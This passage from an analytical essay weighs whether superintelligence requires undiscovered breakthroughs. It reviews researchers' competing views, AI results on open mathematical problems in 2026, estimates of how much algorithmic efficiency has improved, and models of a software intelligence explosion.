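Benson-Tilsen replied that the ideas he meant are much rarer than ordinary improvements. Most researchers never have one, a lucky researcher has one, and only an exceptional genius has several. He argued that having AI do researchers' routine work would free up their time but probably not even double the rate at which such ideas arrive. He compared optimists to people who see the number of horses pulling a carriage go from one to eight and predict that horses will soon pull a skyscraper, when vehicles became that powerful only after engines were invented.

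Demski's examples support him less than they seem to. Both changes of method were new uses of reinforcement learning, which is decades old, and researchers had published the technique of learning from human preferences in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made it famous. The examples show that companies can adopt a good idea when they need one, but neither change required the kind of insight that Benson-Tilsen thinks is missing. But they also suggest that the idea behind the next change may already have been published. Retrying also works only if some of the attempts go in the right direction and failure shows up quickly. Both conditions hold for a method that makes training cheaper, but they may not hold for one whose benefits appear only after a machine has spent a year learning.

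### Byrnes and the brain's learning method

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI modelled on the brain might behave, also thinks that today's methods lack something essential. But he expects one fairly simple method to supply it, while Benson-Tilsen expects it to take many ideas. In June 2025 Byrnes argued that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, already uses this method.

The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it starts out nearly blank and runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. He argues that the algorithm is fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the small human genome, and evolution had little time to add to them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design later produced farming, science and rockets, none of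 which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the six layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does.

Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, however much developers add to them. His test is whether an AI can start a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Groups of people have done this, so some algorithm can. But he argues that language models get most of their power by imitating people, which quickly brings them to a level they then struggle to pass. Children learn differently, as deaf children in Nicaragua showed when they created a grammatical language without having one to copy.

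His view leads him to guess that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level mind at human speed and train it from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that went into training a leading language model in 2022. If he is right, the chips needed for superintelligence have been on sale for years, and it could be developed outside the large data centres that governments monitor.

Byrnes also expects the change to be very fast. Because a system of this kind has to work everything out for itself, he expects most of the effort to go into making it useful at all. Going from there to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of work and no more than two calendar years. He compares this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without human examples. Reaching the level of a good human player was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra work. On his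 account, superintelligence could follow within months of the first impressive result, even if the system never improves its own design.

The weakest part of the case is the hardware estimate. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of the best gaming card of 2025. Byrnes can reply that the number of connections is a bad measure of how much useful information a brain stores. That may be true, but the estimate then depends on his opinion of what the brain computes. A small genome is also weaker evidence of a simple method than it seems, because the programs that define and train a large neural network are short too, and researchers took decades to find them.

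Other critics suspect that the cortex, much like a language model, builds a model of the world by prediction, and that AI lacks something like the older brain structures beneath it. In that case, developers could add the missing parts to existing systems. Byrnes's best evidence is the efficiency gap between brains and machines. The gap is real, and it shows that a better way to learn exists, but not that it is simple or that people will discover it all at once.

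A different objection is that if such a profitable method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes answered in 2025 by asking why nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize attached. A problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite a great reward, even if its solution turns out to be elegant. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a language model proved the hypothesis. Byrnes had expected language models to remain a convenience for researchers, like a search engine, but in mathematics they are already much more than that.

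### World models, symbols, experience and generalisation

Some laboratory leaders say that little is missing. Four well-known researchers disagree with them, and each names a different gap.

Yann LeCun says AI lacks a world model, an internal model of how the physical world behaves that lets a system predict the results of its actions. People know, without having read about it, that a glass pushed off the edge of a table will fall. LeCun wants a network to predict an abstract summary of what will happen and then plan with that, rather than predict every detail of the next video frame, since most of the detail is unpredictable and unimportant. His 2026 argument against training on text alone doesn't apply to the many leading systems that also learn from images and video, so he disagrees with other developers mainly about how a machine should learn from such data.

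Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the missing piece is symbols. A program that applies the rules of multiplication gets the right answer for numbers of any length, but a network that has learned from examples may succeed on short numbers and fail on longer ones because it has picked up patterns instead of the rules. Marcus wants hybrid systems that join networks to explicit rules and variables. In 2025 he argued that companies had begun to prove him right without admitting it, because their models did much better when they could write and run computer code. He has a point, but if a network only has to call on ordinary software, the missing piece has existed since the 1950s, which weakens the claim that a breakthrough is missing.

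Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Believers in scaling often quote the essay, and many readers took language models as proof of its argument. But in a 2025 interview Sutton called language models a dead end, because they learn what people would say rather than what happens when they act. He wants agents that pursue goals, see the consequences and keep learning throughout their lives. Since 2024 companies have come closer to this by rewarding models for solving problems, but the models stop learning once they are released.

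Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, did as much as anyone to make scaling work. He now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that what they learn on one task helps them less on another. He compared them to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in five to twenty years.

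The four proposals overlap more than their labels suggest. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever all want a machine that learns from its surroundings as efficiently as a child does, but they disagree about how to build one. Their disagreement is some evidence that nobody knows how. It doesn't show that four separate breakthroughs are missing, because one new method might satisfy several of the proposals.

### Continual learning and sample efficiency

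Almost every such list includes continual learning and sample efficiency. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old skills. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

A company normally trains a language model, fixes its internal numbers and releases it. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time, and it can keep notes in a file, but a conversation doesn't change the network itself. An employee absorbs thousands of small lessons in a year on the job, whereas a model with notes is more like someone with amnesia who keeps a very good diary. If the company continues training the model on a new task, it can damage older skills, because the same numbers store many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

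With an unlimited budget, a company could keep its model from forgetting by retraining it every night on all its earlier data plus the day's events. But one day's events might provide only a handful of examples, and a network that needs thousands would learn almost nothing from them. Continual learning may therefore require better sample efficiency.

Language models train on far more text than people read. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each by the age of 40 has read 200 million words. Benson-Tilsen predicted in 2025 that, for the next few years, no language model trained on only ten times as much text as a well-read person has read would match the leading models of the time. On these figures, that would be two billion words, less than 1/5,000 of what Llama 3 was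 trained on.

Demski thinks the difference is less fundamental. He points to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, entrants reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He also notes that larger models learn more from each example. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 was far less capable than the models of 2025. Demski replied that the entrants had tiny budgets, and that companies had little reason to use data sparingly while they could still get more. Both points are reasonable, and a large company could settle the matter by spending heavily on such an experiment.

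Sample efficiency matters most where examples are slow or expensive to get. A learner that needs a thousand attempts to master a task can, with enough machines, make a thousand attempts at a short proof in an afternoon. To learn to build a company the same way, it would have to start a thousand companies and wait years for each result. If the only feedback is success or failure, each attempt provides at most one bit of information, however long it took. Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. Developers who rely on language models would collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated one for the AI to practise in, whereas a person just takes the job and gets better at it.

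This makes it plausible that superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, requires better sample efficiency, since their definition covers virtually every field, including those where experience is scarce. But an AI might instead learn from a simulation or from the records of other businesses, and copies of it could share what each has learned. If such substitutes work in every important field, poor sample efficiency would make superintelligence more expensive to build but would not prevent it.

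### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen and Demski both took it for granted that models do badly at truly new work. When Demski asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. He wrote that newer versions made the same errors, only in ways that were harder to spot. Mathematics has since provided an unusually clear test, because an open problem has no solution to copy and other people can check the proof.

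The first important result, which OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026, was a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the problem was simple to explain and mathematically deep. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed in September, and a batch of solutions to 372 open problems followed in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the announcement was four pages long and the computer-checkable version of the proof was 17 million lines long.

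To find out how unusual this was, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Share per year | Resolved since May 2026 | Share per year at that pace |
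|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

The models' success rate doesn't fall towards the top of the table, as it would if they could solve only neglected or easy problems. However, companies may have put extra effort into the most famous problems.

Binder found no support for the suspicion, held by some mathematicians earlier in 2026, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. If true, it would have helped the sceptics' case, because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, without any new theory. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third in both groups. The share of counterexamples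 was similar in OpenAI's October batch, where Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 among the 372 results, or 21%.

The amount of computation used is also evidence against the idea that these systems succeeded by brute force. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that finding the solution took 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on average, or about $110. Using Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, that equals seven and a half hours of one person's thinking. Even if each success also required ten failed attempts of the same size, the total would be about 80 hours, while Binder estimates that an average mathematics paper takes more than four months of work. These estimates are rough, because the companies publish little about their methods. The Navier–Stokes solution took far more computation, 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at $2.7 million, but this still equals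 only about 21 years of one brain's activity.

### How original the results are

A proof can be new without containing a new idea, so the count alone doesn't show whether the models are creative. The Navier–Stokes result is a poor test because people dispute where its method came from. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen it.

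The October results are more useful. One of them concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, where the real part equals 1/2. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros in even a narrow strip of fixed width on either side of that line. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the proof contains a new sieve, a tool for sifting whole numbers, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

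Another result settles whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because the obvious approach required defining the whole numbers in terms of fractions with a certain type of formula, which nobody could do. The model's proof avoids that step. People often describe human creativity as seeing that a problem everyone is struggling with doesn't need solving.

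The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which is to replace one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that have almost nothing to do with each other, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also remarks that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A sceptic who dismisses these solutions as uncreative because they only recombine published ideas would therefore have to dismiss most human mathematics too.

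In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in all 372 papers could use them for all sorts of new things. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and announced no progress on roughly nine in ten. Some of those may need an idea the model can't come up with, while others may only need more time.

### Which premises survive

The mathematical results most weaken Benson-Tilsen's fourth premise, that performance so far is weak evidence. One of the three shortcomings he listed, poor work on truly new tasks, no longer holds in mathematics. Another was that a person with a model's knowledge would do far more with it, but finding Sauer's trick useful in two unrelated fields is what one would expect of such a person. He also predicted that language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own in the next few years.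 In mathematics, that prediction held for little more than a year, though people still chose the problems.

Benson-Tilsen could apply his own rule and conclude that proving theorems takes less general intelligence than everyone thought. That may be true, but anyone can say the same after every success, so it is convincing only if the sceptic said in advance which achievements would count. Benson-Tilsen did, predicting that models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. The new sieve may be an early example, but a few months is too short a time to tell whether mathematicians will adopt many such concepts.

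The shortcoming in sample efficiency remains. The models found proofs cheaply, but they had trained on far more text than anyone could read, so their success doesn't show that they learn efficiently. It doesn't test continual learning either, because a model can solve a problem in a few hours and forget it afterwards. The results also don't test LeCun's argument about world models, since a proof doesn't require predicting physical events such as a glass falling. Marcus can point out that a symbolic program checked many of the proofs, and Sutton can point out that rewarding a model for correct solutions is a form of learning from experience. Sutskever's concern about generalisation is harder to dismiss, because models could excel at mathematics and still generalise poorly if companies have trained them heavily on it.

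The first two premises are about what minds need and how evolution supplied it, and no theorem bears on them directly. A strong mind may well need many ideas, but the known ones can now do more, which weakens the third premise. Pretrained networks with further reinforcement learning went well beyond what either man had seen them do in 2025.

The third premise also assumed that people would have to find the remaining ideas. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* suggests that the time people take to settle conjectures may indicate how long open theoretical problems in AI will take to solve. At the historical rate of 1% a year, half of a set of problems would be solved in about 69 years, but at the rate of the past six months, half would be solved in about a year. If the missing ideas in AI resemble mathematical conjectures, a new paradigm could arrive soon. Scott Alexander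 also argues, on other grounds, that one could.

Finding a missing idea in AI is only partly like proving a mathematical conjecture, which has an exact statement and a proof that a computer can check. Some questions in AI research are nearly as clear, such as whether a change lets a network reach the same score with less compute, and machines may answer those quickly. But nobody has defined exactly what it would mean to learn a job as a person does, and testing a candidate method could take as long as learning the job.

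## How much past progress came from a few breakthroughs

If superintelligence needs ideas that nobody has had yet, it helps to know how much new ideas have contributed to AI so far. Most progress may have come from a few breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Or it may have come from many small improvements and much more compute. Small improvements arrive fairly steadily, so forecasters can extend the trend, but breakthroughs are too rare to form a trend they could extend.

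### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. Suppose the first model to get 70% on some test took 2.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, and three years later another model gets 70% with 10²¹ FLOP. The compute required has fallen 27-fold, so methods became three times as efficient each year (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

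Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the study on which Cotra based her low estimate. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used in 2012, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. That figure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. A later study of image recognition found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round up to threefold.

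For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a known formula for a model's error:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The team assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages every year, and chose the percentages that best fitted about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so methods became nearly three times as efficient each year.

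Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many different tests on one scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. Some low-compute models learn from the answers of larger ones, and the compute count usually leaves out the larger model's training.

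| Source | What the models had to do | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Match AlexNet on images | 1.7× | 1.6× if AlexNet had stopped early |
| Ho and colleagues | Predict text | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests on one scale | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catch up with an earlier model | – | 16× to 60× |

The ranges for language are so wide because there are few models to compare and companies often keep their training compute secret. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued, it would amount to 244-million-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

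Efficiency ratios also tend to leave out any idea that opened a gate, in the sense used above. A ratio compares the compute that an older and a newer method need to reach the same score. If the older method levels off below that score, no amount of compute would be enough, so the ratio can't be calculated.

### The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues

Ho and colleagues' figures imply that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

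They began with ablation, which means removing one ingredient from a system to see how much worse it gets. They replaced parts of a small modern transformer, such as its method of tracking word order and its schedule for slowing learning, with older versions. Most changes accounted for less than a 1.5-fold gain, and their combined gains were smaller than expected. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one group of changes would have given a 3.5-fold gain if the separate gains had multiplied, but together they gave only 1.3-fold.

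At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny training run, the changes the team tested together made the modern system 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network it replaced. The team then multiplied that gain by other researchers' estimates for three changes it hadn't tested: the mixture-of-experts design (2×), better data (3×) and better ways of cutting text into pieces (1.6×). The total is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

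The team suspected that some inventions are worth more in large runs than in small ones. To check, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, at a range of sizes. An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look directly back at every earlier piece. For each design, they fitted a curve of the form

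removable error = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. They found α = 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The difference looks small, but its effect isn't. To halve its removable error, an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much compute, while a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much. Each time the error halves, the transformer's advantage therefore grows 18-fold.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level of the long-run trend in notable models' compute, gives the breakdown below. Gains multiply, so the last column counts them in doublings.

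| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row is a correction to a rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra compute on a bigger model. By their rule, someone with 100 times more compute would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team, which named its test model Chinchilla, found that this rule gave models too little data. By the team's figures, the model should be about 8 times larger and trained on 12.5 times as much text. The better rule required no new machine or design, so developers could have followed it from the start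 if somebody had run the right experiments.

So two changes account for 88% of the doublings. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that an earlier version of the analysis gave 91%, with the curves extended to the trend's 2025 value of 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The total is much less certain than the ranking. The largest models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the team extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, although the same two changes would still dominate. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than these curves predict. The estimated total is also 6.5 times smaller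 than the 22,000-fold gain that the team set out to explain.

### Gains that grow with scale

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can grow with scale. A mixture of experts is a network with many parts that uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Suppose this design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with only enough compute for the smaller run would see a 10% gain, which is easy to mistake for noise. At the larger scale, the same design, unchanged, would cut a company's training bill by three-quarters.

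The real design seems to behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute. The two studies disagree about the size of that advantage. One estimates it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion before Gundlach and colleagues did. His team added three popular techniques that work at any scale to a small version of GPT-2 and gained about 3.5-fold in total. Techniques that depend on scale, chiefly the transformer and its relatives, give gains of 10-fold to 50-fold or more in large models. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. It seemed to offer little when it appeared in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had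 memory to spare, but it later became important in large ones.

Scale dependence makes the yearly growth figures harder to interpret. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer and companies had only built larger ones, efficiency measured against LSTMs would still have risen every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but efficiency measured against the previous year's transformers would not have risen at all. Forethought reports that, in the earlier version of the analysis, methods had by 2025 become about 21,400 times as efficient for a developer whose compute had grown along the historical trend, but only 155 times as efficient for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about 14 doublings compared with 7, and the transformer accounted for most of the 7.

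### The case for many small changes

Genewein and colleagues say that efficiency has improved largely through many incremental changes that add up, rather than through a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The best evidence for this comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. Entrants can't enlarge the model or change the data, and they document every record. Gundlach analyses the results in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The vast majority of records beat the previous one only modestly, yet the gains since GPT-2 in 2019 come to roughly 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. But some of the tricks probably work only on models that small, and the contest doesn't allow the changes in scale that made transformers so valuable.

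Better data may also consist of many small changes, since choosing, cleaning and writing training text is laborious work that improves bit by bit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a model recipe and a text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on every pairing of recipe and text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, cites spending on data as further evidence, noting that two data-labelling companies each had revenues of around $1 billion. But data quality may matter most for small models, because large ones have room to learn from mediocre text as well. The 12-fold gain may therefore not hold for the biggest runs.

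Patel and Han also warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. Much of it went into letting developers use more compute. As networks grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and data can move too slowly between chips. A technique that fixes one of these problems may save no compute in a small run but still make a large run possible.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. At a fixed, small scale, progress has come from many modest improvements to models and data. Over the decade, compute grew greatly, and a few ideas determined how well developers could use it. Ho and colleagues found that the extra compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

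They do disagree about how much the transformer contributed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the 2024 study, puts it at almost two years of progress. If the compute needed halves every eight months, two years is an eightfold gain, far less than 352. The estimates differ mainly because the formula of Ho and colleagues assumes a better method helps small and large runs equally. When they let the exponents change, the formula fitted their data almost as well, so those data can't show whether the assumption is right. Gundlach and colleagues changed the network and measured the result, which is better evidence, though only at small scales.

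The case that progress came mostly from a few ideas is weaker for the years since 2023. Anson Ho notes that models improved a lot in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent ideas do. Almost none of these measurements cover reinforcement learning, which supplied much of the recent progress.

### Neural networks before 2012

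If an idea outperforms the alternatives only at large scale, hardware and ideas are not independent requirements for progress. Someone can have the right idea and drop it because it does no better than the alternatives on the computers available at the time.

Neural networks spent more than twenty years in that position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits. It combined convolution, which searches for the same small pattern everywhere in an image, with backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each link in the network to reduce the error. These were later the two main ingredients of AlexNet. For much of the next two decades, most researchers preferred other methods, which were easier to train and did about as well on the small datasets they had. Then in 2012 AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, after about a week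 of training on two graphics cards made for video games.

Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. According to Moravec, AI programs ran at a million operations a second until about 1990, and at that speed the training would have taken about 16,000 years. Researchers who compared methods on such machines could not have seen how good AlexNet's method would become.

Besides better hardware, AlexNet depended on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first released in 2009, and on some newer training techniques. Ho and colleagues describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network at its original size but trained it with modern techniques, which cut its errors by 60%. Better training techniques would therefore have helped a good deal even in 1989.

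By the test of the unlimited buyer, the obstacle to training a network like AlexNet in 1990 was mostly cost. One of the fastest supercomputers of that year, which could do a few billion operations a second, could have trained it in about five years, and a buyer could have paid people to label a million photographs. But nobody had a good reason to pay, because the only way to get evidence that the method would work at that scale was to run it at that scale. Cheap graphics cards later made the experiment worth trying with less confidence that it would work.

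Training language models with rewards for correct answers followed a similar course. Trainers have almost nothing to reward when a model solves only one problem in a million. Ho thinks the technique would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, although people could have thought of it then. It became worthwhile only after scaling produced models that sometimes succeeded.

Better hardware can bring an idea's date forward, so the dates in the table of routes at the start depend partly on compute. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times. Researchers would need less skill or luck to notice it. By the same logic, if compute stops growing, some ideas will go undiscovered, so those who expect hardware to run into limits around 2030 should also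 expect slower progress in methods.

A missing idea for superintelligence could thus already be in a published paper that few people read because its method does no better than the standard one in small tests. This possibility is a reason to expect surprises while compute is growing quickly, but it doesn't help identify the paper.

This argument has limits. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, transformers had about a sixfold advantage over LSTMs even at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single graphics card can perform in minutes. The advantage grew with scale but was visible even in small experiments, at least to people who already knew how to train a transformer. The argument also doesn't apply to an idea like the one Byrnes expects, which would run on a gaming card, because more hardware won't necessarily help anyone find it.

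### Improving methods without new chips

Scale dependence also affects what could happen once AI does most AI research. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster while the stock of chips stays the same. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on one ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

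If r is above 1, doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency and each round of improvement speeds up the next, whereas if r is below 1, the process fades.

Researchers estimate r from past progress, and scale dependence may have inflated those estimates. In Davidson's example, suppose somebody invents the mixture of experts when training runs are small, and compute then grows a thousandfold. After that growth, the idea looks like a fourfold gain. With fixed compute, the gain would have been perhaps 1.1-fold, and a group of AI researchers with no new chips would get only that smaller gain.

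Davidson accepts the argument but thinks its effect is small, because of how he guesses AI companies measure their progress. In another invented example, a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should run the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because the company compares each year's methods with the previous year's, which already include the transformer, so the result can be distorted by only one year's growth in compute rather than a decade's.

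On these figures, the correction removes about a quarter of the measured growth rate. That could still decide the outcome if r is close to 1. An r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, and growth would fade instead of exploding. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model that Karthik Tadepalli published in October 2026, suggests that reality may be this finely balanced. An explosion happened in 49% of its simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Davidson wants AI companies to publish measurements to replace his invented numbers.

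Forethought adds that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new ideas usable, AI researchers who start with training runs of 10³² FLOP may find many useful ideas that were worthless at 10²⁷ FLOP. Past progress would then be weak evidence for or against an explosion.

Davidson's correction doesn't address whether researchers limited to 2025 compute would have found the 2026 methods. Josephson doubts that they easily could have, because the most valuable techniques are hard to recognise in small experiments. Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few runs are done at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers had a few years earlier. A company that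 stopped buying chips would keep that advantage, so its AI researchers could still find ideas that work at the scale it had already reached, but they might overlook those that need a larger one.

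## Whether the route is already known

Some people who run AI companies doubt that anything essential is waiting in a neglected paper, because they think they already know how to build AGI and perhaps superintelligence. But "we know how to build it" can mean different things:

- People have a complete recipe and only have to follow it on a larger scale.
- People have a parts list. They know which components the system needs but haven't built them all or joined them together.
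- People have a search method. They don't know the remaining steps, but they have a reliable way to find each one.

Flu vaccine makers rely on a search method. They can't say today what the 2030 vaccine will contain, but every year they track circulating strains and produce a new vaccine in time for winter.

If AI developers already have a complete recipe for superintelligence, no breakthrough is missing. A list of the necessary parts is harder to judge, because engineers may have a working design for some parts and only a name for others, which would still require breakthroughs. A forecaster who relies on a search method to find the route accepts that breakthroughs are missing and is predicting how soon they will come.

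### Scaling as a complete recipe

The scaling hypothesis comes closest to a complete recipe. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen set it out in 2020, soon after OpenAI described GPT-3. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

In the strong form of the hypothesis, researchers first need a design that works much the same way at every size. Then they can simply train bigger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on that data. In the weak form, researchers have no such recipe. They still have to work out the brain's algorithms module by module, and big computers mainly help them search.

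Gwern's argument starts from what a network must learn to predict text. It first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then facts. Only a little error remains after that, but the words the network still predicts poorly tend to be those that depend on following an argument or guessing what a character wants. For instance, being able to multiply helps it predict the last line of a long multiplication. Gwern therefore expected the last small gains in prediction to require something close to general intelligence.

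The hypothesis has done well as a forecast that bigger networks would gain abilities nobody had planned, but it describes current practice less well. According to Genewein and colleagues, later training stages, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use more compute than pretraining. They also argue that more compute alone is a poor way to solve hard problems. Even a chess program can't succeed by examining every possible move, and needs good shortcuts for deciding which moves to consider. A large network can learn such shortcuts from data, which is roughly Gwern's point, but Genewein and colleagues expect the returns to diminish eventually, after which somebody will have to add something new.

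### A parts list from 2024

*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* claimed less than Gwern did. It distinguished being able to say "Let's go ahead and implement X" from being able to ask "What if we tried something like Y?", and placed the field at the second stage. As an example of Y, it sketched a very large network with further training and some way of learning as it works, but added that anybody at a leading laboratory would have dozens of better and more specific ideas.

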